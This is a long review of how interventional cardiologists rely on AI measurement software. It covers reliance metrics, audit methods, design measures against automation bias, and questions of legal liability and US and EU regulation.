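*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses two measures that leave out cases in which the person and the software agreed from the start. When the person is right at first and the software is wrong, relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the person keeps the right answer. B kept it three times and gave it up four times, so B's relative self-reliance is 3 ÷ 7, or 43%. When the person is wrong at first and the software is right, relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switches to the software's answer. If B was wrong at first on 34 of the narrowings that the software measured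 correctly and switched on 17 of them, B's relative AI reliance is 50%.

One coronary study recorded cardiologists' decisions before they saw the software's output. In *Stepwise Assessment of Computational Coronary Physiology and Plaque Vulnerability* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2025), 87 Chinese interventional cardiologists chose treatments online for up to 25 moderate narrowings each. They decided first from the angiogram and patient details, then again after seeing QCA measurements and a flow ratio computed from the angiogram. They changed 416 of 1,975 decisions (21.1%). In 322 cases they switched from a stent or bypass surgery to drug treatment alone, and in 94 they switched the other way.

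In the other 79% of decisions, many of the cardiologists' first choices would already have agreed with the flow ratio, so they didn't necessarily ignore it. A better measure is the switch fraction, which divides the number of switches towards the software's answer by the number of first choices that conflicted with it. It would not show whether the switches were right, though. Li, Ding and colleagues cite 86% to 93% agreement between this type of flow ratio and pressure-wire FFR, so some cardiologists may have switched because of a wrong value.

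### Weight of advice

Operators often move part of the way towards a reading, which a count of acceptances and overrides cannot capture. Weight of advice measures how far they move:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

An operator who first estimates a narrowing at 60%, sees a software reading of 80% and settles on 75% gives the reading a weight of (75 − 60) ÷ (80 − 60) = 0.75. A weight of 0 means the operator ignored the reading, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it.

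The operator's estimate has also crossed the 70% treatment threshold, so the plan may change from a flow test to a stent. Any weight of 0.5 or more would have had that effect. The weight is 0.75 whether the true narrowing is 62%, in which case the operator has made a commission error, or 78%, in which case the software has helped. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that weight of advice and the switch fraction both describe how much people rely on AI, but not whether they should.

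A small weight can matter just as much near a cutoff. An operator who moves from 68% to 71% after a reading of 80% has a weight of 0.25 but crosses a 70% cutoff. The measure is also unstable when the operator and the software nearly agree. Moving from 60% to 65% after a reading of 62% gives a weight of 2.5, though the reading probably had little to do with the change. When the first estimate equals the reading, the formula divides by zero.

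Bruun, White and colleagues (2022), in *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death in advanced cancer*, excluded those undefined cases and capped weights above 1 at 1. They asked 283 palliative care clinicians to estimate patients' chances of surviving two weeks, then showed them the same advice, labelled as coming from either an algorithm or another clinician. The average weight was 0.44 for the algorithm and 0.31 for the clinician. This suggests that the clinicians preferred machine advice, whereas the supposed source made little difference in the experiment described earlier. However, doctors in the palliative care study believed the human advice came from a nurse, and nurses believed it came from a doctor, so some may have discounted it because it came from another profession.

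The correct weight to give an AI reading varies by operator. Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, explain that a weight of 0.5 works best when the adviser is, on average, as good as the person receiving the advice. British general practitioners using a cancer risk calculator gave its advice close to that weight. If AI-QCA measures narrowings better than an operator does by eye, that operator should give it more than half the weight on clear images, and less when the outline is visibly wrong.

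### How a laboratory could audit its reliance

An audit should record the operator's own estimate before the software's reading appears. A nurse could write it down as the operator calls it out. Asking for an estimate may make operators look more carefully than usual, so the audit could understate how much they normally rely on the software.

The software should log every edit to the frame, the outline and the borders of the narrowing, with the values before and after. Someone also has to record what the operator did next, because using a pressure wire, placing a stent and leaving the artery alone are different responses to the same reading. Operators' stated reasons are less useful. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that common explanations for overriding drug alerts, such as "Will monitor", gave little insight into alert fatigue.

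The audit then needs a reference reading from people who have seen neither the software's measurement nor the operator's decision. If the software supplies the reference, as in the Ultreon reader study, every error that operators accept counts as a correct answer. Independent readers of the angiogram would avoid that problem, but they can make the same mistakes as the software because they see the same image. A pressure wire is a better check on the decision to treat, and OCT or IVUS is a better check on stent size. Auditors can't rely only on patients who had a pressure wire, though, because a falsely low software reading may be why an operator didn't use one.

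Reviewers should sample accepted readings as well as overrides. Suppose operators accept 950 of 1,000 readings and override 50. Reviewers check all 50 overrides and find that 30 corrected a wrong reading. They then check 100 randomly chosen accepted readings and find four wrong, which suggests about 38 wrong readings among the 950. Operators therefore accepted 38 of roughly 68 wrong readings, an over-reliance rate of 56%. This estimate is very uncertain because the sample contained only four errors. The number of wrong readings accepted could plausibly be from about 10 to 90, giving a rate between 25% and 75%. Reviewers would have to check several hundred accepted readings to get a useful estimate for the laboratory as a whole, and far more to compare individual operators.

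Operators who behave identically can have different override rates if their cases differ in difficulty. Suppose two operators each override 5% of readings in simple arteries and 40% in complex ones. If 80 of the first operator's 100 patients have simple disease and only 20 of the second's 100 do, their overall override rates will be 12% and 33%. Override rates for drug alerts can differ even more between settings. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, clinicians overrode 4% of alerts about certain painkillers in emergency care and 52% in family and internal medicine.

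Separating cases by difficulty can also show whether operators know when to doubt the AI. In the ejection fraction trial, cardiologists changed the AI's estimates by an average of 4.2 points on poor images and 2.0 points on good ones. They changed sonographers' estimates by 4.3 and 3.5 points, respectively. The cardiologists therefore changed the AI's estimates most where the AI was probably least reliable. In a coronary audit, the difficult group should include diffuse disease, overlapping arteries and heavy calcium, and readings close to a treatment cutoff should form a separate group.

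Laboratories could also track outcomes for patients whose operators went against a measurement. *Prognostic significance of compliance with fractional flow reserve guidance* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) did this for pressure-wire FFR, which doesn't involve AI. Operators went against the FFR result in 201 of 1,119 arteries (18%), mostly by leaving an artery untreated despite a value of 0.80 or below. Over five years, 13.4% of those arteries were linked to a cardiac death, heart attack or unplanned repeat procedure, compared with 7.8% of arteries where operators had followed FFR.

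That gap suggests that overriding a good measurement can harm patients, and it remained after adjustment for differences such as the length of the narrowing and the amount of calcium. But operators were not randomly assigned to follow FFR, and they may have had reasons for their choices that the records don't show. Most of the recorded failures were unplanned procedures, which are more likely when an artery had no stent at the start. The average also doesn't show which overrides were right.

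### How reliance changes with use

A single audit can't show whether operators are becoming more dependent on the software. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) defines four effects that a trial could measure. The table applies them to an invented example. After a year, operators who have never used the software make 80 correct decisions per 100, and those using it for the first time make 90. Operators who have used it all year make 85 with it and 76 without it.

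| Effect | Comparison after one year | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First use against no use | 90 − 80 = +10 |
| Habituation | Use all year against first use | 85 − 90 = −5 |
| Global | Use all year against no use | 85 − 80 = +5 |
| Skilling | Software withdrawn after a year against no use | 76 − 80 = −4 |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. A trial that reported only the global effect would show a benefit of five decisions per 100, but not that the benefit had halved from ten. Operators could have lost the other five by accepting more wrong readings or by ignoring more right ones. Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviews to find out which, and the two error rates from an audit would also help.

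Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" trial to estimate all four effects. Some operators always have the software, some never have it, and others start or stop using it at staggered times. Many trials instead randomize patient by patient whether the clinician gets help, so the unassisted decisions come from people whose habits the software may already have changed. Only 51 of the 274 randomized trials they reviewed dealt with changing behaviour. The ejection fraction trial also randomized individual examinations, but blinding limited the problem because the cardiologists could hardly learn to trust the AI in particular.

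A stepped double wedge trial would be difficult to run in one catheterization laboratory. With five time periods it needs at least ten operators, and more for the most efficient version. It also assumes that the software stays the same throughout and that operators don't influence one another. Companies update coronary software, and colleagues often discuss the same angiogram, so a trial would probably have to assign whole hospitals and avoid updates while it ran.

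### Confidence and behaviour

Asking operators how much they trust the software is much easier than auditing them, but their answers can mislead. In the EuroPCR 2026 survey of 43 clinicians, reported by EMJ, less experienced users became more confident about all five uses of OCT after seeing hypothetical AI-assisted images. Experienced users became significantly more confident about recognizing high-risk plaque, failed stents and the narrowing responsible for a patient's symptoms.

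The participants made no treatment decisions in the survey and had no wrong readings to reject. Their confidence could have risen because the images would help them, or because coloured labels made difficult images look easy. Afterwards the two groups' confidence no longer differed significantly, but their skill may still have differed. In the eye-tracking study of Ultreon, which did test people's answers, experienced participants were right much more often than inexperienced ones. A laboratory that judged operators by confidence alone might stop supervising those who still need it.

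Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, warn that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. Someone can distrust a system and still have to use it, or trust it simply because it tends to agree with them. They reviewed 22 experiments that measured behaviour instead, but 20 of those tested novices, so even these better measures have had little testing on specialists.

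Clinicians' accounts of how they handle conflicting advice may also be unreliable. Pálfi and colleagues describe an earlier study in which experienced general practitioners said they ignored a cancer risk calculator when it conflicted with their own judgment. In Pálfi and colleagues' own experiment, with different doctors, the calculator's influence did not fall substantially when it conflicted with the doctors' judgment.

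## Ways of working that reduce over-reliance, and what they cost

Clinicians are poor judges of how much a reading has influenced them, so asking them to be careful is unlikely to be enough. Even very experienced radiologists often followed wrong suggestions in the mammography experiment that Sánchez reviews. A laboratory can change the order in which operators see information, and a designer can change what the software shows. Researchers have tested many such changes, but mostly in other areas of medicine or outside it, and no trial appears to have tested any of them on operators during coronary procedures. Most of the changes also take extra time or lead people to reject some correct readings.

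### Estimating before seeing the software's reading

If an operator says "about 60%, test the flow" before the software's figure appears, and the software then reports 80%, the disagreement is obvious. But operators who have committed to an estimate may not change their minds when the software is right.

In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026), 240 trainee teachers in China read classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. One group answered before seeing AI advice and again afterwards, another saw the advice first, and a third had no AI. Half of the 12 recommendations were misleading. Compared with the group that saw the advice first, the group that answered first had 1.9 times the odds of getting both the plan and the reason right when the advice was misleading, and 0.82 times the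 odds when it was correct. The second difference could be due to chance, but the data are compatible with odds up to 40% lower, so the experiment doesn't rule out that answering first makes people do worse when the advice is correct.

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists checked animal X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's results from the start, and eight made a provisional diagnosis before seeing them. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71% of the time and the second group 65%.

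The radiologists who decided first revised only 70 of 10,560 judgments after seeing the AI's results, equivalent to about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI. The AI alone was right 94% of the time, compared with 90% for these radiologists and 91% for those who saw its results from the start. Deciding first gave them some protection against the AI's errors, but they also ignored much of its correct advice.

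Deciding first doesn't necessarily take longer. The veterinary radiologists spent about 190 seconds per image either way. In Everett, Bunning and colleagues' *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), 70 American physicians worked through written cases with a language model. Those who answered before using the model took 688 seconds per case, and those who used it from the start took 631. This 57-second gap could be due to chance, but it grew to 92 seconds when the investigators excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions. Overall scores were similar, at 82% for those who answered first and 85% for the others, but the physicians who used the model from the start scored about nine points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

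Everett and colleagues also noticed that the physician's answer, which the model had received along with the case, seemed to influence its supposedly independent analysis. AI-QCA doesn't have this problem because it never receives the operator's estimate. But with a planning system that includes a language model, such as CA-GPT, the operator should not enter any estimate until the system has given its advice.

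In the catheterization laboratory, the software could hide its figure until the operator has called out an estimate and a plan, which could take a few seconds. An OCT console could show the plain images before adding the coloured calcium marks. But visual estimates are usually too high, and committing to one could make an operator cling to it. The laboratory could avoid this by agreeing in advance to measure flow whenever the operator's estimate and the software's reading lead to different plans. This rule is based on clinical reasoning, and no experiment has tested it.

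### Outlines that are easy to check and correct

Marchetta and colleagues recommend that coronary software show its outlines and measurements and let operators verify them quickly. Bennett and colleagues warn that clinicians who aren't required to stay engaged can make more errors than those who regularly intervene in the analysis.

Whether people correct an error depends partly on how much work the correction takes. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people recruited online to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The investigators had actually written the figures and included errors. Half the participants only had to mark wrong figures, while the other half also had to correct them.

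Having to enter the correct figure changed the kinds of mistakes participants made more than the number. Those who had to do so made fewer corrections and missed more errors, but they also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared after adjustment for other factors.

The kind of error mattered much more. Participants caught 82% of figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of those from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for a valid figure, even though the rules were on screen. In coronary work, an outline that crosses into another artery is like a wrong digit, because anyone who looks can see it. A reference marker on a diseased stretch is more like an error of understanding, because the outline may look perfect and the operator has to know what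 a healthy reference requires.

Correcting outlines takes the most effort where errors are most likely. Bennett and colleagues cite evidence that AI tools for heart ultrasound need more corrections and take longer on poor images. In radiotherapy, where clinicians outline organs and tumours on scans, starting from automatic outlines cuts the total time by 20% to 40% compared with drawing by hand, according to Baroudi, Brock and colleagues (2023) in *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy*. Coronary operators would save less, because most judge the artery by eye instead of drawing outlines, so correcting one is extra work.

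A designer could let the operator drag a border or reference marker and see the percentage change immediately. The software could also offer a single button that marks a reading as unreliable, so the operator can film another view without first repairing the outline. Beck and colleagues' results suggest that the button would lead operators to reject more wrong readings but also more correct ones. Developers could estimate how much work the corrections take by measuring how much of the outline's edge people redraw. Baroudi and colleagues report that measures based on the edge predict time savings better than the Dice score, which compares areas.

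### Showing how uncertain a reading is

If the software showed how uncertain each reading was, operators could save their checking for the doubtful ones. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several kinds of decision support and found that showing the AI's confidence helped people follow it when it was right and rely on it less when it was wrong. Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a more elaborate version, which shows physicians using ChatGPT the model's usual accuracy and a colour indicating its confidence in each case.

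A simple warning flag can mislead clinicians because it turns a small difference in the AI's confidence into a large difference in their behaviour. In *Who Goes First?*, the AI flagged findings when its confidence was 0.6 or higher. Radiologists who saw its results from the start reported 20% of findings just below this threshold and 48% of those just above it. Radiologists who decided before seeing the results reported 25% and 40%. A coloured "significant" label on a computed FFR of 0.80 might similarly make operators treat 0.80 and 0.81 as very different results.

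A range would be more informative. In the earlier example of a 62% narrowing, an outline error of 0.2 mm at the tightest point gave readings from 54% to 69%. The software could show "62% (54–69%)", and the operator would see that the American guideline calls for a flow test anywhere in that range. If the reading in the same artery were 66%, the range would be 58% to 74%, and the operator would know that an outline error of that size could change whether the narrowing seemed severe enough to treat without a flow test.

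Wide ranges could lead to more pressure-wire tests, because many readings lie near a cutoff. A narrow range could also give false reassurance, because the ranges above allow for errors at the narrowest point but not for a reference diameter measured in diseased artery. Software that doesn't detect diffuse disease could show a narrow range around a figure that is much too low.

### Letting the software withhold a reading

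Software could withhold its reading when it detects a likely error. Developers often test this design with simulations, assuming that clinicians who see no reading will decide just as they would without the software.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, checked that assumption with 259 American clinicians. Each treated nine hypothetical patients, based on real cases, who were in hospital with severe breathing problems. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, alone or in combination, and each had its own treatment. The clinicians worked on the first three cases without AI. For the other six, one group saw all of the AI's predictions. The other group saw the same predictions, except that a message saying the model "defers to you" replaced the wrong ones and a few correct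 ones.

The table covers only the conditions for which the AI's prediction was wrong or the investigators chose to withhold it.

| Result | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated a condition the patient did not have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Failed to treat a condition the patient had | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the extra unnecessary treatments but not the extra missed ones. The clinicians seem to have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, although they had all confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. Another possible explanation is that the predictions still on the screen drew their attention to the other conditions.

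Missed treatments increased by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision support tool in practice and by two points among those who had. Experience with such tools may help, but the experienced group also included more physicians and older clinicians, and the investigators did not test statistically whether the increase differed between the groups.

The design would probably work less well in a real catheterization laboratory. The investigators knew the right diagnoses and could withhold every wrong prediction, whereas coronary software would have to detect its own errors. It could detect overlapping arteries or incomplete dye filling fairly easily, but a diseased reference segment is harder. It might also have to withhold readings often in emergencies. Marchetta and colleagues point out that operators treating a heart attack choose their views to find and open the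 blocked artery, so the views needed to analyze the other arteries may not exist.

If coronary operators reacted as these clinicians did, some would take a missing reading to mean that the artery was healthy. The message shown in place of a reading should therefore give the reason and the next step, such as "arteries overlap here, film another angle". The experiment tested only one message, so this wording is a reasonable guess.

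### Explanations

Explaining an AI's answers to clinicians may not help them catch its errors. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 clinicians, using some AI models that were deliberately biased. The explanations highlighted the areas of the chest X-ray that had influenced the prediction, which were often irrelevant when the model was biased. Clinicians' baseline accuracy was 73%. Biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

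Later work has found much the same. In *Engaging with AI*, visual explanations did not significantly improve how well people matched their reliance to the AI's accuracy. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

The AI can instead present the evidence for and against each option without recommending one. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) tested this approach and found that people did not seem to think about their decisions very differently. Only 62.6% of participants looked at both sides of the evidence in every round, although they could earn a substantial bonus for good decisions.

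Specialists may need explanations of individual readings less than other people do. Ziadeh and Knoche report that experts depend less on such explanations because they can judge the underlying data directly, and care more about how the model works in general. Extra information can also overload people, who then tend either to accept the AI's answers or to stop using it.

For a coronary operator, the outline is probably the most useful explanation of a stenosis reading, because the operator can compare it with the edge of the artery. A heat map showing which pixels influenced the software would be much harder to check. General information about the software could be a brief on-screen note that it is less reliable in diffuse disease and tends to place the far border of a narrowing too early.

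### Training and accountability

Training that includes examples of AI errors should teach operators what a wrong reading looks like and remind them that readings can be wrong. The evidence that it works is weak. Beck and colleagues gave some participants three wrong figures at the start and others three correct ones, and found no measurable difference in how well the two groups judged the next seven. But nobody told the participants which figures were wrong, so the experiment tested exposure to errors without feedback. In the trial described earlier, physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI were still misled by errors planted in the AI's advice.

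Errors that break a rule probably deserve the most training time, since Beck and colleagues' participants rarely caught them. A coronary course could pair angiograms with wrong readings and have operators find the fault before seeing the answer. The faults could include a reference marker in diffuse disease, lipid marked as calcium and a wrong image scale. The course should also include plenty of correct readings, because seeing only failures could teach operators to distrust software that is usually right.

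Making people answerable for their accuracy is another option. In a laboratory experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and a colleague found that people held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer automation errors. Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate 10%, but this did not improve accuracy. The bonus may have been too small, or the participants may already have been doing their best.

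Accountability can also encourage over-reliance. In the chest X-ray experiment described earlier, radiologists missed somewhat more of the mislabelled cancers when they believed the AI's result would stay in the patient's file, although the numbers were small. If a laboratory asks operators to justify every override but never questions the readings they accept, accepting becomes the easier choice. Reviewing a sample of both overrides and accepted readings would avoid this.

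### When safeguards discard correct readings

Clinicians can gain little from good software. In *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception*, three radiologists looked for a bowel obstruction on children's X-rays. The AI detected 81.7% of cases, while the radiologists detected 49.7% on their own and 47.6% with its help. The share of healthy children they correctly cleared did rise with the AI, from 77.1% to 93.0%. They seem to have accepted the AI's negative readings more readily than its positive ones. An operator who did the same with AI-QCA would leave narrowings untreated.

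Studies of language models provide similar evidence. In Goh, Gallo and colleagues' *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), physicians using a language model did significantly worse than the model alone. They may have rejected good advice or lacked practice in asking for it. Everett and colleagues designed their trial partly in response to this study. In their trial, the model alone scored slightly higher than physicians in either group, though the difference could be due to chance.

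Coronary software that gave readings only when they could affect treatment might keep experienced operators' attention better than software that measured everything, though less experienced operators might prefer a reading every time. This is an inference from Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues' *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), in which people made a series of personal finance decisions with AI advice that was always sound. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable accepted less of the advice as the session went on. They accepted more when the AI stayed silent on some decisions, apparently because they had less advice to weigh against their own views. Participants who felt less knowledgeable tended to accept less advice from an AI that was sometimes silent. These results may not carry over to coronary procedures, because the participants were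 not necessarily experts and the AI's silences were random.

Many experiments make safeguards look better than they would be in practice, because their AI is wrong so often. Beck and colleagues found that people with negative attitudes to AI were more accurate, although they also rejected more correct figures. But four of the seven figures used to score them were wrong, which favoured people who distrusted the AI. Half of the advice in Yan's experiment was misleading.

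Coronary software is right much more often, so a safeguard that leads operators to reject more readings can cause more errors than it prevents. Suppose the software gives 90 correct readings and 10 wrong ones, and a safeguard reduces the share of wrong readings that operators accept from 60% to 40%. That prevents two errors. If the safeguard also raises the share of correct readings that they reject from 5% to 8%, it causes about three new ones. With this software, a safeguard does more good than harm only if it cuts the acceptance of wrong readings by more than nine percentage points for every point it adds to the rejection of correct ones. This assumes that every rejected correct reading leads to an error and that both kinds of error do equal harm.

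When an operator rejects a correct AI reading, the harm depends on what they do next. Checking with a pressure wire takes a few extra minutes, but placing a stent based on a visual estimate may mean treating a patient who did not need it. A safeguard therefore does less harm if it sends doubtful cases to another test than if it only makes operators more suspicious of the AI.

### A short checking sequence

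An operator could ask these questions after making an estimate and seeing the software's reading.

| Question | Stenosis | Calcium | Stent size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the frame adequate? | Dye fills the artery, and no other vessel crosses it | Dye has cleared the blood, and the wire's shadow is not in the way | The image is clear, and its scale matches the catheter's known width |
| Does the outline follow the vessel? | It follows the edge of the dye, especially at the narrowest point | The marked area has the sharp edge of calcium | It follows the lumen or the EEL, whichever the sizing rule uses |
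| Is the reference segment healthy? | Both reference markers are on healthy-looking artery | Not needed, but unmarked frames nearby also show no calcium | The stent's two ends will land on fairly healthy artery |
| Does a second method agree? | Pressure wire | A balloon opens fully before stenting | OCT or IVUS |
| Does the size fit the vessel seen? | Not needed | Not needed | The stent looks right beside the artery and the catheter |

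No experiment has tested this sequence as a whole. Experiments outside cardiology provide the evidence for making an estimate first. The frame requirements come from the software's technical limits. Marchetta and colleagues list the requirements for computed flow as good image quality, little overlap, enough dye and suitable angles.

Checking the outline is a required step in FFRangio. For AI-QCA and OCT calcium marks, the case for this check is clinical reasoning based on studies of where the software goes wrong. The case for checking the reference segment is also clinical reasoning, based on the comparison of AI-QCA with IVUS. No study shows how many more errors operators would catch by making either check.

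Using a second method has the most coronary evidence to support it. OCT recordings in FLASH showed problems that remained after AI-QCA-guided stenting, though the trial doesn't show that finding these problems helped patients live longer or have fewer heart attacks. The sizing rules come from trial protocols, and comparing the stent with the vessel on the screen is ordinary clinical judgment.

An operator can answer most of these questions in seconds, but a second method adds time, equipment and some risk. It makes most sense when the reading is close to a cutoff, when it conflicts with the operator's own estimate, or when the anatomy is difficult. Marchetta and colleagues consider imaging from inside the artery particularly important in calcified or diffuse disease, in the left main artery, at the opening of an artery and at branch points. A second method is also worth the delay when the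 software suggests a larger stent than the operator expected, because an oversized stent is harder to correct than an undersized one.

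## Who answers for a decision made with the software

When a patient is harmed because an operator placed the wrong stent or left a narrowing untreated, the operator, the hospital that bought the software and the company that made it may each have to answer for it. American clearance documents leave the final decision to the physician. Whether that is fair depends largely on whether the physician could have caught the error in the time available.

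### Whom an injured patient could sue

In Britain and the United States, a patient who wants compensation usually has to prove negligence, which means showing that someone owed them a duty of care and fell short of it, and that this caused the harm. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (Holm, Stanton and Bartlett, 2021) describes the choices facing a patient in England after a doctor follows wrong AI advice. The patient could sue the hospital as the doctor's employer, sue it directly for failing to provide a safe system of care, or sue the software's developer or manufacturer. Finding out which of them was at fault can be slow and expensive.

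In the catheterization laboratory, the operator controls the filming angle, the final outline and the choice of stent. The hospital controls training, staffing and the equipment for a second measurement. The manufacturer controls the software's accuracy and the information users get about its weaknesses. The table applies ordinary negligence principles to the errors described earlier, and is a rough guide rather than settled law.

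| Error | Could the operator have seen it? | Who has most to answer for |
|---|---|---|
| The outline runs into a side branch | Yes, on the screen | Operator |
| The image scale is wrong | Only by comparing the artery with the catheter | Hospital or manufacturer, depending on the source of the error |
| The reference marker sits in diffuse disease | Often not on the angiogram | Manufacturer, if it gave no warning about diffuse disease |
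| The operator used the software in an artery its clearance excludes | Yes, from the instructions | Operator, and the hospital if it allowed this routinely |
| Nobody trained the operator to correct outlines | Not applicable | Hospital |

### The same injury with a wrong reading and a correct one

In the earlier sizing example, the artery's true reference diameter was 2.67 mm, for which the 20% rule gives a 3.0 mm stent. Suppose the software measures 2.95 mm instead, and the operator follows the rule and implants a 3.5 mm stent, which tears the artery.

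The patient's lawyers would want to know why the reading was too high. If the reference marker sat where the artery widens at a side branch, the saved image would show it, and an expert witness could testify that a careful operator would have moved the marker. If the scale was wrong, the outline would still have looked right, but the lawyers could point out that MPXA-2000 lets users recalibrate against the catheter. If few competent operators do that routinely, however, skipping it is probably not negligent, and the claim would shift towards the hospital or the manufacturer.

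Now suppose the software correctly reads 2.67 mm. The operator thinks the artery looks larger, overrides the reading and implants the same 3.5 mm stent, with the same result. The manufacturer is no longer a plausible defendant because its product worked. The hospital may still be liable as the employer. The operator needs a good reason for the override, such as an OCT measurement showing an EEL of 3.6 mm. A visual impression that the artery was larger is a much weaker defence when the correct diameter is in the record.

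The patient's injury is the same in both versions, but the software's reading supports the operator's defence in the first and the patient's claim in the second.

Claims over an untreated narrowing are harder to prove. If the software reads a severe narrowing as mild and the patient later has a heart attack, the patient has to show that treatment would probably have prevented it. In the five-year study of pressure-wire results described earlier, problems later occurred in 13.4% of arteries where operators went against the measurement and in 7.8% where they followed it. Even if going against the measurement caused the whole difference, it would account for only about 42% of the events in the first group. That is less than half, so a court that requires proof that the decision more likely than not caused the harm could reject a claim that rests on these figures alone.

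### American rules on software that reads images

In 2016 Congress exempted some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device, as the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. To qualify, software must meet four criteria, and coronary measurement software fails the first because it analyses medical images. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) non-binding guidance on how it interprets the law, lists measuring images among the functions still regulated as devices and gives the example of software that estimates FFR from a CT scan. By the same reasoning, AI-QCA, automated calcium marks and FFR computed from an angiogram are all devices.

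The fourth criterion requires that clinicians be able to review the basis for a recommendation themselves, so that they don't rely mainly on the software. The FDA warns that automation bias can cause errors of both commission and omission, and that it increases in urgent situations because users lack time to consider other information. For that reason, software meant for critical, time-sensitive decisions can't meet the criterion.

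The FDA issued this guidance on 29 January 2026, replacing a version published three weeks earlier. The earlier version had moved most of the discussion of time-critical decisions from the third criterion, which covers the kind of advice, to the fourth. The National Law Review reported that some of the old wording remained, possibly by oversight, and the FDA then deleted two leftover references. Time pressure now matters mainly because it prevents clinicians from checking the software's advice.

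A company might try to avoid device regulation with a program that doesn't process images but suggests a stent based on OCT measurements the operator types in. The program might pass the first criterion, but it would probably fail the third if it named one stent when several were reasonable. If the company intended it for use during emergency PCI, it would also fail the fourth. CA-GPT, the planning system described earlier, analyses OCT images itself, so it would count as a device in the United States.

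The passage on automation bias helps determine which software is exempt from regulation as a device. Coronary measurement software is regulated either way, so the passage gives its makers no specific duty to reduce the bias.

### What clearance documents ask of the operator

The FDA cleared MPXA-2000, the AI-QCA program used in FLASH, in March 2023. The software presents its outlines for "review and manual editing", and clinicians must not treat its results as the "sole, irrefutable basis for clinical diagnosis". Medipixel took the wording of this warning from the clearance of QAngio XA, the older program it used for comparison. QAngio XA users have to select the vessel before the program outlines it, but MPXA-2000 finds the vessels automatically, so the same warning now applies to users who have done less of the analysis themselves.

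Medipixel tested the software alone on 305 American angiograms, and its outlines passed with a Dice score well above the required 0.8. Outlines that score this well can still be wrong at the narrowest point.

The FDA (2026) clearance for Ultreon 3.0 says physicians may use pressure readings along with the patient's history, their expertise and clinical judgment. The public summary doesn't say this about the AI's calcium, lipid and EEL displays or explicitly tell physicians to check them, though Abbott's full user instructions may. The OCT catheter is intended for vessels 2.0 to 3.5 mm wide and not for the left main artery, so an operator who relies on it there would find it harder to blame the manufacturer.

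Ultreon also marks frames in red when its confidence rating for the lumen outline is low. An operator who sized a stent from a red frame would have ignored a visible warning. But the warning can fail, and Abbott reports a 2% rate of incorrect outlines that the software rated as high confidence. If one of those outlines led to the wrong stent, the manufacturer would bear more responsibility.

Abbott studied how people use the new features and concluded that the features introduced no user errors likely to cause significant harm. The summary omits the number of participants and whether any of them saw a wrong outline, so the study is weak evidence that operators would catch one.

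Other clearances also leave the decision with clinicians. Under the AccuFFRangio clearance, as reproduced by Innolitics, only "the responsible clinicians" may use the results. AccuFFRangio is a different product from the FFRangio system in ALL-RISE. According to Innolitics, a cardiologist must use SpectraWAVE's X1-FFR or supervise its use. Innolitics also notes that Boston Scientific's AVVIGO+ reached the market without clinical performance data because the FDA judged it equivalent to an earlier system based on non-clinical tests.

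The FDA accepts in its guidance that clinicians may have no time to check software in an emergency, but it clears coronary software on the understanding that they will use their own judgment. These positions are legally consistent, since the FDA reviews devices before sale partly so that clinicians don't have to verify everything. But testing the software without an operator can't show whether operators will notice its mistakes during a procedure.

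### European rules and the delay to 2028

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override it, and stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. A separate article requires organizations that use such systems, including hospitals, to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

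These duties do not yet apply to coronary software. The European Parliament agreed to postpone them until 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, including medical devices. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley (2026). The date is 2 December 2027 for what Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* calls stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment and education. Coronary software often runs as a stand-alone program too, but it still falls under the medical device rules.

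The timetable or the duties could change again. Taylor Wessing, another law firm, explained before the delay became law that AI medical devices would remain high-risk. It also described a separate European Commission proposal from December 2025 to make the medical device rules the main framework for these devices.

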